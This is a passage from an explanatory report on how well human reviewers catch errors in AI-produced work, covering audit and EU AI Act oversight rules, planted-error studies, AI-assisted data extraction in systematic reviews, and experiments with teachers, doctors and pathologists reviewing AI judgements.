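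The reviewer concentrates on the audit team's significant judgements and doesn't recheck every invoice. They discuss these judgements with the team, read selected working papers and decide whether the papers support the conclusions. The partner in charge can't date the audit report until the review is complete, so the reviewer has something close to the veto that Elish's argument implies is needed. The reviewer's interest is only partly separate, though, because most reviewers work for the firm that collects the client's fee.

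Accountants' rules address AI more than those of the other two professions do. The code lists automation bias as a threat to accountants' objectivity, according to Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *Technology does not break the Code. But it does test it*. IESBA (2026), the board that sets the code, emphasised in July that accountants remain responsible for their judgements whatever the level of automation. That responsibility doesn't require another person to review the work.

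The most detailed advice comes from *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), published by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council. It lists five kinds of fault in a language model's output: fabricated information, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. In some of its examples, the fault starts with the user's instructions. An auditor might ask a tool to assess a company's financial controls one at a time and then combine the results. Unless the auditor also asks about weaknesses that the controls share, the overall assessment may be too favourable even if each part is right, and checking only the parts would not reveal the problem.

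The FRC defines a "human in the loop" as someone who directs, authorises or reviews the system while it runs. A single auditor who writes the prompt and reads the result meets that definition. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) notes that the FRC's guidance lets either people or other language models do the review steps, and leaves the extent of the safeguards to professional judgement. The engagement quality reviewer still has a role but concentrates on the significant judgements, so if an agent misreads an invoice, the person who set it the task may be the only one who could notice.

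All three professions favour having a separate person review the work, and the bank and audit rules partly separate the reviewer's interests from the producer's. None requires the reviewer to form a judgement independently of the original work. A validator may build a rival model, and an assurer may repeat a calculation without looking at the original, but either can instead start from the finished work and look for faults in it.

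### What the EU's AI Act asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems rather than a profession. Under *Article 14* (European Commission), companies that supply "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The oversight should match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

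The supplier must also enable the overseer to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a modest demand. Skitka's students knew their aid could fail, yet followed most of its wrong instructions. A supplier could arguably comply by providing training or an on-screen warning, without showing that overseers then catch more errors.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a second person, so the person operating the system may also oversee it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. One of them can be the operator, according to the Act's explanatory text (*Recital 73*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), and both may work for the same organisation. EU or national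 law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, even though a false match in those settings could lead to someone's arrest or deportation.

None of this applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but the technical standards that suppliers need were late. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The heat-pump report probably wouldn't count as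 high-risk, and neither would most of the analysis that offices ask agents to write.

### How much reviewers caught before AI

All these rules assume that a competent reviewer will find a useful share of the errors. Researchers have tested this assumption by planting errors in human-made work.

Some of the best-known experiments involved medical journals. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper the *BMJ* had accepted and sent it to reviewers. In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt and colleagues (1998) wrote up a fictitious trial of a migraine treatment, with 10 major and 13 minor errors. In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with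 nine major and five minor errors, and trained some of the reviewers after the first paper.

Other researchers gave people spreadsheets to inspect. Howe and Simkin (2006), in *Factors Affecting the Ability to Detect Spreadsheet Errors*, planted 43 errors in a spreadsheet. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, planted eight errors and had students search for them alone before meeting in groups of three.

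| Study | Reviewers | Planted errors counted | Average share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 journal reviewers | 8 | about 25% |
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 journal reviewers | 10 major | about 34% |
| Schroter and colleagues | journal reviewers before training | 9 major | 29% |
| Howe and Simkin | 228 students | 43 | about 67% |
| Panko, working alone | 60 students | 8 | 63% |
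| Panko, groups of three | the same students | 8 | 83% |

The journal reviewers caught few errors, even though they were experts in their field and had no part in the work. In Baxt and colleagues' experiment, 68% of the reviewers failed to notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. Training barely helped. Schroter and colleagues' reviewers found 2.58 major errors on average in the first paper, then 2.71 and 3.0 in the next two. Godlee and colleagues asked some reviewers to sign their reports and hid the authors' identity from others. Neither measure changed how many weaknesses the reviewers found, which is evidence that a signature alone does little.

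Reviewers in these experiments may have noticed more errors than they reported, since a reviewer who finds a fatal flaw has little reason to list the others. But if that explained most of the misses, the reviewers who rejected the paper should have reported the fewest errors. In Baxt and colleagues' experiment they reported the most, 39% of the major errors. Those who wanted to accept the paper, and so would have let the errors through, reported the fewest, 17%.

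Spreadsheet inspectors probably did better because they knew they were looking for errors and could check many of them against material in front of them, whereas a journal reviewer often has to realise that a paper lacks something. The kind of error also mattered. Howe and Simkin's students found only a little over half of the formula errors, which take some reasoning to spot, but did better on mistakes in typed data.

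Panko's groups never found an error that all their members had missed alone. They only pooled what each person had found, and one group even lost an error along the way. If three people each catch 63% of the errors and their misses are independent, together they should catch

$$1 - (1 - 0.63)^3 \approx 0.95$$

The groups reached 83%. People therefore tend to miss the same things, as the AI reviewers in Litvak's test did, so a third reader adds less than if each reader missed things independently.

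These figures give a baseline for studies of how people review AI output. Missing half the errors in an agent's report doesn't show automation bias, because the reviewer might have missed as many in a colleague's report. An experimenter needs a comparison to show the bias, such as Skitka's students who faced the same events without the aid, or the same flawed report with a person's name on it. Reviewers in ordinary offices may miss a larger share of errors than these figures suggest, because each of these documents contained at least eight errors, and people miss a larger share when errors are rare, as Evans and colleagues' radiologists did.

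### Planting errors to measure a reviewer

An office can measure its own reviewers' detection rate in the same way, and the result also gives an estimate of how many real errors remain. If the reviewer finds $s$ of $S$ planted errors and $n$ real ones, the estimated number of real errors is

$$N = n \times \frac{S}{s}$$

Suppose the colleague in the ministry finds nine real errors and six of the ten planted ones. His detection rate is 60%, so the report probably had about 15 real errors and about six are still in it.

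A small test gives only a very rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. If he finds six of ten planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for his true rate runs from about 26% to 88%, so the same report could have had as few as ten real errors or as many as 34. If he finds 60 of 100, the interval narrows to between about 50% and 70%. Few offices would plant 100 errors in one report, but they could spread them over a year's work.

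The estimate is also accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Wrong digits are fairly easy to catch, so a test made only of them will overstate how well the reviewer finds real errors. The office should count mistaken objections too, because a reviewer who rejects every figure would score 100%. And if reviewers can tell which reports contain planted errors, the test measures how they work when they know they are being tested.

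Some organisations already use planted errors for training. According to the Government Analysis Function, Britain's energy department runs sessions in which analysts examine a deliberately sabotaged model to become familiar with the department's quality-assurance log. The sessions don't measure how many errors the department's assurers catch.

American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, published in June 2026, discusses bored employees who miss AI's mistakes. In it, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends planting errors, tracking who catches them and sharing the results anonymously. Arizent's *Leigh Coney*, a short profile, describes Coney as the founder of a firm that builds AI systems for investment companies and the author of working papers on adopting AI. The article quotes one of these papers on why experts relax when a draft looks right. Its main figure comes from a poll of 230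 American bank professionals, 34% of whom chose automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety arrangements. The poll measures bankers' concerns, and the article gives no data on how often bank reviewers catch or miss errors.

Coney also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are before and after they check an AI's work, and looking for those with high confidence and low accuracy. Panko's students were overconfident when they inspected the spreadsheet alone, with no AI involved, so a bank that finds this pattern shouldn't assume the AI caused it. Another suggestion is to bring in outside experts occasionally, because they haven't grown used to the system and may catch what regular reviewers miss. A bank could test this by giving both groups the same reports with planted errors.

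## Checking figures that an AI extracted from documents

Copying figures out of documents is one of the simpler steps in producing an analysis, and it should be easy to check because the right answer is usually in front of the evaluator. Beck and colleagues planted errors in work of this kind and asked 2,784 people recruited through the online platform Prolific to find them. They posted the study as a preprint in September 2025 and published it in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026.

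### An experiment with ten emissions figures

Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure, supposedly from an AI, for one year and one "scope". Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other indirect emissions such as business travel. The worker had to mark the figure correct or incorrect. Under the rules at the bottom of every screen, a valid figure had to cover the whole company, be an absolute amount in tonnes of carbon dioxide or its equivalent, and belong to the right scope.

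The researchers wrote the figures themselves, without using an AI, so they could control which ones were wrong. They copied the kinds of errors that language models had made in an earlier study. Experts had already worked out the right answer for each table.

The researchers varied three things, with two settings each, which made eight groups:

- Half of the workers had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure incorrect. The others only had to mark it.
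- The first three figures were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the rest.
- Half could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

Everyone then judged the same seven figures, four wrong and three correct, and only these counted towards the results. Beck and colleagues measured each worker's accuracy, corrections, overcorrections and missed errors.

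Workers judged about 67% of the seven figures correctly. That is a weak result, because someone who rejected all seven without looking would have scored 57%.

### Errors that match the source

Detection depended heavily on the kind of error.

| Planted error | Share of workers who caught it |
|---|---|
| Altered digits | 82% |
| Right table, but the value for another year or scope | about 77% |
| Value that breaks one of the definition rules | 31% |

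A worker could catch the first two kinds by finding the right cell and comparing numbers, but had to understand what the number measured to catch the third.

The main reason for the 31% was probably that workers didn't know the accounting rules, rather than that they trusted the AI too much. They also did badly on a correct figure that required similar knowledge. BlackBerry's report gave two versions of its Scope 2 emissions, one based on the average emissions of the local electricity grid and the other on the electricity that the company had contracted to buy. The figure presented as the AI's was correct, but only 21% of workers accepted it, so trusting the AI more would have helped them here. With so few tables, though, the 31% may partly reflect one especially hard table.

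Many of the worst errors in an analysis are of this third kind. Suppose the agent writing the heat-pump report correctly copies a sales figure from a trade association's table, but the table includes air conditioners that can also heat a room. The colleague opens the source, sees the same number and marks it as correct. The growth rate and the case for the subsidy are then based on figures that include a different product. A wrong digit might have done less harm and looked odd enough for someone to notice.

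A reviewer's overall detection rate therefore depends on the mix of errors. Suppose he catches 80% of copying errors and 31% of conceptual ones. In a report with ten errors, he'll catch about seven on average if eight are copying errors and two are conceptual, but only about four if those numbers are reversed. As agents get better at copying, a larger share of their remaining errors may be conceptual, and detection rates could fall even if reviewers work as they did before.

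Expertise helps, but trained people also disagree about definitions. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, trained evaluators labelled journal articles, for instance by whether the researchers had shared their data. An audit changed roughly a third of the data-sharing labels it covered, and many of the disagreements came from different readings of the definition rather than from oversight. A second reader who misreads the definition in the same way won't catch the error. It would help more to write down the definition, such as what counts as a heat pump, before anyone extracts a number.

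### Effort, attitudes and rewards

When workers had to type the right value for each figure they rejected, they accepted more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer of the correct ones. This is probably because accepting a figure took one click, while rejecting it took more work.

The effect on accuracy is less clear. In the preprint's simple comparison, workers who had to type corrections were slightly more accurate, at 68% against 66%. A regression that adjusted for factors such as age, attitudes and time spent found no difference. The published abstract reports the fall in corrections and the rise in accepted errors, but not the effect on accuracy. The safest reading is that the requirement made people more reluctant to reject anything, with little net effect on accuracy in this test. The BlackBerry figure may have helped to hide the harm, since a worker who was reluctant to reject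 it would correctly accept it without understanding it.

The rise in accepted errors matters more for an office that mainly wants to stop errors. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct the ones it rejects, so that finding an error doesn't create work for the person who found it. In the ministry, the colleague could mark doubtful figures and leave the official to fix them, though both may then have to read the same source.

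Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey on AI and automation. More sceptical workers caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while those who liked AI more accepted more wrong figures. Something else about the sceptics might explain this correlation. Beck and colleagues worry that AI researchers, who tend to view AI favourably, may miss errors when they evaluate their own systems.

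An office shouldn't conclude that sceptics will always be more accurate. They also rejected more correct figures, and this test favoured suspicion because most of the seven figures were wrong. Let $\Delta_d$ be the amount by which a sceptic's detection rate exceeds a colleague's, and $\Delta_o$ the amount by which her overcorrection rate exceeds his. She is more accurate only if the share of wrong figures, $p$, satisfies

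$$p > \frac{\Delta_o}{\Delta_d + \Delta_o}$$

If a reviewer catches ten percentage points more of the errors than her colleague but wrongly rejects five points more of the correct figures, she is more accurate overall only if $p$, the share of figures the agent gets wrong, is above one third. With an agent that gets 5% of its figures wrong, she would be less accurate than her colleague, though she would still let fewer errors through. Whether that's a good trade depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a mistaken objection.

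The bonus made no meaningful difference. It may have been too small, or the workers may already have been trying their best. A bonus also couldn't make up for the accounting knowledge they lacked.

The accuracy of the first three figures made no meaningful difference either. Some workers may have judged each figure separately, and others may have had firm views about AI that three examples couldn't change. Workers who missed the early errors also had no reason to become more careful.

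Workers spent an average of 55 seconds on figures they judged correctly and the same on figures they misjudged, so time was a poor guide to whether a particular judgment was right. In the regression, workers who took longer over the whole task caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

### What the experiment can't settle

The workers had completed a median of 523 online tasks, but they weren't analysts. An analyst who knows the subject should catch more of the conceptual errors. However, the errors were far more common than in the output of a good current system, which probably made them easier to catch. So detection rates in an ordinary office could be higher or lower than theirs.

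The experiment also had no group that read the tables without an AI's figure, so it can't show how much of the failure was due to automation bias. Participants detected the four planted errors at an average rate of about 67%, which is close to the rate for Howe and Simkin's students, who worked with a spreadsheet and no AI.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) compared online workers who saw a language model's suggestions with workers who didn't, collecting more than 7,000 labels from 410 people. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they did make them more confident, and people tended to follow them. The tasks required interpretation and had several reasonable answers, so following a suggestion wasn't necessarily a mistake. Still, this tendency to follow suggestions would mislead an office that measured its agent's accuracy by how often reviewers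 left the agent's answers unchanged.

### How medical reviewers check extraction

Researchers who write systematic reviews have long had to check extracted figures. A systematic review gathers the studies on a question, such as whether a drug works, and combines their results. Someone has to copy each study's numbers into a standard table and sometimes calculate figures that the study doesn't give.

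Often one person extracts the data and a second verifies it against the paper. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* describes a common version, in which junior people such as medical students extract the data and a more senior author verifies it. In the more demanding method, two people extract the data separately and compare results. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews, requires this for outcome data.

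Gartlehner (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, gives error rates from earlier research on human extraction:

| Method | Range of error rates |
|---|---|
| One person extracts | 34–36% |
| One extracts, another verifies | 16–24% |
| Two extract independently | 14–16% |

Adding a second person made a large difference, and having that person work independently made a smaller one. The gap between the last two rows is uncertain because the ranges draw on several studies. For routine figures, having a second person check the first person's work may therefore provide most of the benefit.

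### Replacing the first extractor with an AI

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the recent comparisons, carried out within six systematic reviews that were already under way. For 63 studies, a version of Claude, instead of a person, extracted the data and a person verified it, while other people extracted the same data in the usual way. Adjudicators who didn't know which method had produced which data compared the results. When the results differed, the adjudicators checked the original paper and corrected the human reference data where it was wrong.

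The comparison covered 9,341 items. This table combines the published results with Gartlehner's breakdown of the errors:

| | AI extracts, person verifies | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

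A major error was one that could lead to a wrong conclusion if nobody corrected it. The two methods were about equally accurate. The AI saved a median of 41 minutes per study, but in a review of nerve blocks for pain after chest surgery, the median time rose from 60 minutes to 85.

The preprint *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* concluded that a language model can improve accuracy. The published version calls the method a potentially viable and more efficient alternative, which better fits a difference of two percentage points. The models were Claude 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet. All three are now old, so a current model would probably leave fewer errors for the verifier to find.

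Smaller studies also found that AI saved time. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, AI extraction took less than 14 minutes per study including human review, 22 minutes less than extraction by hand. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* reports that people worked better and faster when they verified an AI's extraction, but only two people took part, each working on ten studies.

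A randomised trial in Japan seemed to show that AI help did not reduce accuracy. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026), five clinicians completed 20 tasks on papers about mpox, nine with a summary from OpenAI's o3 model. Accuracy was 100% with and without the AI. After statistical adjustment, the tasks took 7.9 minutes less with the summary, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster.

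Challener and O’Horo (2026), in *Comment on “Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System”*, examined the trial's released data and found a mistake in an answer that had been scored as accurate. A participant wrote that a vaccine study began enrolling people in April 2022, but the study's title gives August. The same person gave the number of people with the disease, 309, as the number of vaccinated patients. One specialist, the trial's first author, scored all the answers. Challener and O’Horo also point out that the form asked for no numerical results, and that the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each paper, which often left out the results section. The perfect score is therefore very weak evidence about whether people catch wrong figures.

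### Whether verification really works better there

The 91% in Gartlehner and colleagues' study measures the finished table, which depends on both the AI's draft and the verifier. Comparing it with the 67% among Beck and colleagues' online workers therefore doesn't show that professionals verify better.

If verifiers introduce no new errors, a final error rate of 9% could come from a draft with 15% of its items wrong and a verifier who caught 40% of the errors, or from a draft with 27% wrong and a verifier who caught 67%, the average among the online workers. The study shows that an AI and a verifier together can match the usual human process, but not that the verifiers caught a high proportion of the errors.

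Professionals should still do better, because they know what a clinical trial measures and are likely to recognise more of the conceptual errors. Gartlehner also recommends defining every item before extraction starts, down to the number of decimal places for the average age. An evaluator with such a list can at least see which items are missing.

Extra time doesn't seem to be the explanation. The professionals spent 84 minutes per study on about 148 items, or roughly 34 seconds an item. That is less than the 48 seconds the online workers spent on each of their last seven tables, though the comparison is rough.

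Missing data remained the most common error even with a list. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) similarly found that what the models extracted was mostly right, but that they left out important information. The customised ChatGPT's most common error was to write "not specified" when the paper did contain the data. This kind of error takes longer to check, because a verifier can confirm a number by looking at one table but may have to read the whole paper to confirm that a number is absent. A verifier who is short of time will probably accept "not specified" without checking.

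Software can make it faster to check extracted values against their sources. Elicit, a company that sells an AI tool for systematic reviews, links each value to the passage or table it came from. This should help a verifier catch altered digits. It could also encourage them to check only the linked source, so they could miss an error if the AI took the number from the wrong table.

Accuracy also depends on the type of data. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, found an average accuracy of 73%, with about 25% of cost figures wrong. *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence for Data Extraction in Systematic Literature Reviews*, by Mishra, Vats and Wang, reviewed seven studies published since January 2025 and found accuracy as low as 37% to 67% on some regulatory and clinical-trial tasks. An office can't assume that an agent will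 be 91% accurate on its documents, even after review, just because it was on someone else's.

### Using the AI as an independent extractor

A person could instead extract the data without seeing the AI's version and then compare the two. *Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi-automated second reviewer* found that the tool was 81.4% accurate and human reviewers 86.7%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Whenever the tool and the person agreed, their answer was right. If that held generally, evaluators would need to check only the disagreements. It probably won't hold for every kind of item, because a person and an AI can misread an ambiguous definition in the same way.

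In *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, two people extracted the data separately and finished before they consulted Claude's output. This protects them from anchoring on the AI's numbers, but it loses most of the time the AI could save, since people still do all the extraction.

Someone also has to resolve the disagreements. The two methods in Gartlehner and colleagues' study differed on 22.8% of items, or about 34 per paper. An office could limit the extra work by independently extracting only the figures that matter most. The colleague in the ministry might look up the five numbers the subsidy depends on before he opens the draft, then verify the rest.

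Two more studies should give better evidence on newer models. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is the protocol for a comparison that uses Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cochrane is testing two commercial tools with its own review teams and expected results in the latter part of 2026. According to slides from the National Academies, the Cochrane study will compare people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone. The AI-only group is especially useful because it would show how many errors the human verifier removes.

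## Teachers and pathologists correcting an AI's judgement

A reviewer can usually check a copied figure against its source, but often has only their own opinion to compare with a judgement such as a diagnosis or an estimate. Researchers have tested whether it matters that professionals know a judgement came from an AI, and whether it helps them to form their own view before seeing the AI's.

### A wrong mark from an AI or a colleague

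In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise in the subject they taught. It had five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI grading system had.

The mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four of the five answers correct, which deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh. The others saw work with only one correct answer, which deserved 2, so the mark was too lenient. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the work should get.

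Goulas and colleagues measured the "grading fairness gap", which is the distance between the teacher's mark $T$ and the fair mark $F$:

$$G = |T - F|$$

If a teacher raises the harsh 5 to 6.5, the gap is |6.5 − 8|, or 1.5 points. The gap is 3 if the teacher leaves the 5 alone and 0 if the teacher raises it to 8.

| Suggested mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
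|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Too lenient | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

When the mark was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger if teachers thought an AI had given it (an adjusted difference of 0.300, divided by 1.384). The adjustment accounts for the teacher's county, subject, age, education and similar factors. Without it, the averages differ by 0.200, or about 14%.

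When the mark was too lenient, the AI label made no detectable difference. The confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect larger than the one for harsh marks, so this result alone is weak evidence that the label has no effect when marks are lenient. But when Goulas and colleagues analysed all the teachers together, they found that the label's effect depended on whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient.

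Teachers corrected the harsh mark poorly even when they thought a colleague had given it. They could have found the error by counting the correct answers, yet on average they closed only 54% of the three-point gap. With the AI label they closed 47%, so the label made an existing problem somewhat worse. Nobody marked the same exercise without a suggested mark, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining gap came from the influence of the suggested 5.

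Some teachers may prefer to mark generously. Silicon Canals, in a close reading of the study, points out that generosity moves a mark towards the fair 8 in the harsh version and away from the fair 2 in the lenient one. The larger gaps for lenient marks therefore don't show that teachers are worse at noticing when a mark is too lenient.

Goulas and colleagues think teachers took harshness as a sign of competence, and estimate that the grader's perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions. Teachers also gave these ratings after entering their own marks, and Silicon Canals notes that accepting a mark may have led them to rate the grader more favourably.

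The extra deference to harsh AI marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or rated their own technological literacy highly. The differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain, but they fit Beck and colleagues' finding that people who liked AI accepted more of its wrong figures. An office's keenest AI users may therefore not be its best reviewers.

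The experiment used a vignette, a short invented case. This isolates the effect of a label well, because each person sees a randomly assigned label and everything else on the screen stays the same. It can't measure how often teachers miss an AI's errors in real marking. Each teacher reviewed one mark in a survey that typically took about seven minutes, and no student's grade depended on the answer. Teachers might check less carefully with forty scripts to finish, or more carefully if they expected to explain the grade to a parent. Teachers who use a grading system for months also learn what mistakes it makes, but these teachers had no such experience with the AI in the vignette.

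### The same evidence from an AI or a dipstick

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, found in an experiment that an AI label made doctors less willing to change their minds. They gave 372 Danish primary care doctors six invented cases of patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. For each patient, the doctor estimated the probability of an infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. The doctor then saw a positive or negative result and answered both questions again.

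Some doctors read that the result came from a dipstick, a familiar urine test. Others read that it came from an AI tool that used the patient's medical records and the dipstick result. In both groups, the result had a sensitivity of 80% (80% of infected patients test positive) and a specificity of 60% (60% of uninfected patients test negative).

From these figures one can calculate how far each result should move a doctor's estimate. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of infection by a likelihood ratio, which is different for positive and negative results:

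$$LR_{+} = \frac{0.8}{1 - 0.6} = 2 \qquad LR_{-} = \frac{1 - 0.8}{0.6} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Suppose a doctor thinks an infection is 50% likely, which means odds of 1 to 1. A positive result should raise the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%, and a negative result should lower them to 1 to 3, or 25%. Applying Huang and colleagues' estimates of how doctors responded to the same starting point gives these figures:

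| Result | Bayes' rule | Doctors given a dipstick result | Doctors given an AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

The doctors responded almost perfectly to dipstick results but adjusted their estimates far too little after negative AI results. Across all cases, they moved their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and by 41% less after an AI result. Many hardly used the AI at all. In the AI group, 34.1% of doctors changed their estimate by less than three percentage points in most of their cases, compared with 6.7% in the dipstick group.

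This affected treatment too. Doctors who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were 15 percentage points less likely to drop the prescription after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick, even though they had been given the AI's sensitivity and specificity. Huang and colleagues suggest that medical training teaches doctors to use a negative dipstick to rule out infection, but gave them no such rule for the AI.

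Some of the discounting could have been sensible. The AI used the patient's records, and the doctors had already seen part of that information in the case description, so a doctor who had taken it into account should give less weight to the AI's prediction. But the second part of the experiment makes it doubtful that many doctors reasoned this way. All the doctors saw a dipstick result and an AI result together, and the two always agreed. Some doctors read on every screen that the AI had already used the dipstick result, so seeing it separately gave them little or no new information. They still changed their estimates as much as doctors who believed the results were independent. By Bayes' rule, their average change should have been 7.3 points smaller.

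In a comparison of similar low-risk cases, adding a redundant positive dipstick to a positive AI result almost doubled prescriptions. Someone reviewing a report can easily make the same mistake of counting the same evidence twice. If the agent took its sales figure from a trade association's website, the colleague in the ministry may find the figure there and think it has been confirmed, but the match shows only that the agent copied it correctly.

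When asked what had influenced their use of the AI, doctors who ignored it tended to mention distrust or a lack of transparency. Nobody mentioned legal liability. This may reflect Danish rules, under which compensation for injured patients doesn't require blaming an individual doctor, so doctors elsewhere might answer differently. Each doctor also encountered the tool only once, and experience could make them trust it more or less.

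The teachers gave an AI's harsh mark more weight than a colleague's, while the doctors gave an AI's prediction less weight than a dipstick result. These findings aren't equivalent, because the teachers' AI was compared with a person and the doctors' with a trusted physical test. Psychiatrists in *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* also preferred advice they believed came from people. These results don't support a general rule that professionals trust AI too much or too little. Hiding whether a judgement came from an AI or a person wouldn't reliably help, because the teachers missed much of the error under both labels and a reviewer may need to know the source to anticipate its kinds of mistake.

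### Pathologists and the 25% threshold

Pathologists estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, partly because genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to work. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate this share for 20 images without help. Two weeks later, the experts assessed the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half the images and often wrong on the rest.

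Direct DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates the share in a sample below that level, the test may miss a mutation and mislead the doctors choosing a treatment. Rosbach and colleagues therefore counted an estimate as right if it was on the same side of 25% as the true figure.

The experts made 560 assessments with the AI's help. In 67 of them, the expert's first estimate was on the opposite side of the threshold from the AI's, and the expert then switched to the AI's side. These switches corrected 29 errors and created 38 new ones.

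The AI nevertheless brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average. Without a time limit, their average error was 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and 11.7 with the AI. An estimate can improve and still cross the threshold in the wrong direction. Suppose the true share is 22%, and an expert first estimates 10%, then sees the AI's estimate of 42% and settles halfway, on 26%. The error has fallen from 12 points to four, but the sample now wrongly appears suitable for sequencing.

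Rosbach and colleagues calculate an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560 assessments). The 560 include assessments in which the AI was on the right side of the threshold or the expert had been wrong from the start, so the rate must have been higher among cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong.

The AI may not have caused all 67 switches. Estimates of tumour content vary a lot, and no group repeated the task without the AI, so some experts might have crossed the threshold on a second attempt anyway.

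The experts' final estimates gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier figure a weight of 0.55. A weight of about half can be reasonable, so it matters more whether experts gave bad advice less weight, and they seem to have done so. The AI's figure had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Chance probably exaggerates this contrast, because an expert whose first estimate was unusually bad would tend to do better the second time even without advice. But the weight of 0.30 suggests that experts couldn't fully disregard poor advice.

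For half the images in each session, the experts had only ten seconds. The time limit raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48 and lowered the weight of the expert's own estimate from 0.57 to 0.50. There were 19 harmful switches with the limit and 19 without it, but the average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without. These averages come from very few cases, and a ten-second countdown is a different kind of pressure from a long queue of samples.

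Experts who were more experienced, or who had been more confident when working alone, relied less on the AI. But those who were more confident while using the AI tended to rely on it more. A manager who asks reviewers how confident they are after reading an AI's answer may therefore mistake agreement with the AI for expertise.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

The pathologists had made their own estimates two weeks before they saw the AI's. In a "commit-first" design, people record an answer immediately before they see the AI's, and can then change it. This gives them an independent judgement to compare with the AI's. It also lets an office see when a reviewer has abandoned a correct answer.

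In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this design and two others with 199 online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave suggestions and was wrong about the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some workers saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. Researchers call such measures "cognitive forcing" because they are meant to make people think before accepting an answer.

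The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the results below combine them.

| | No AI | AI suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

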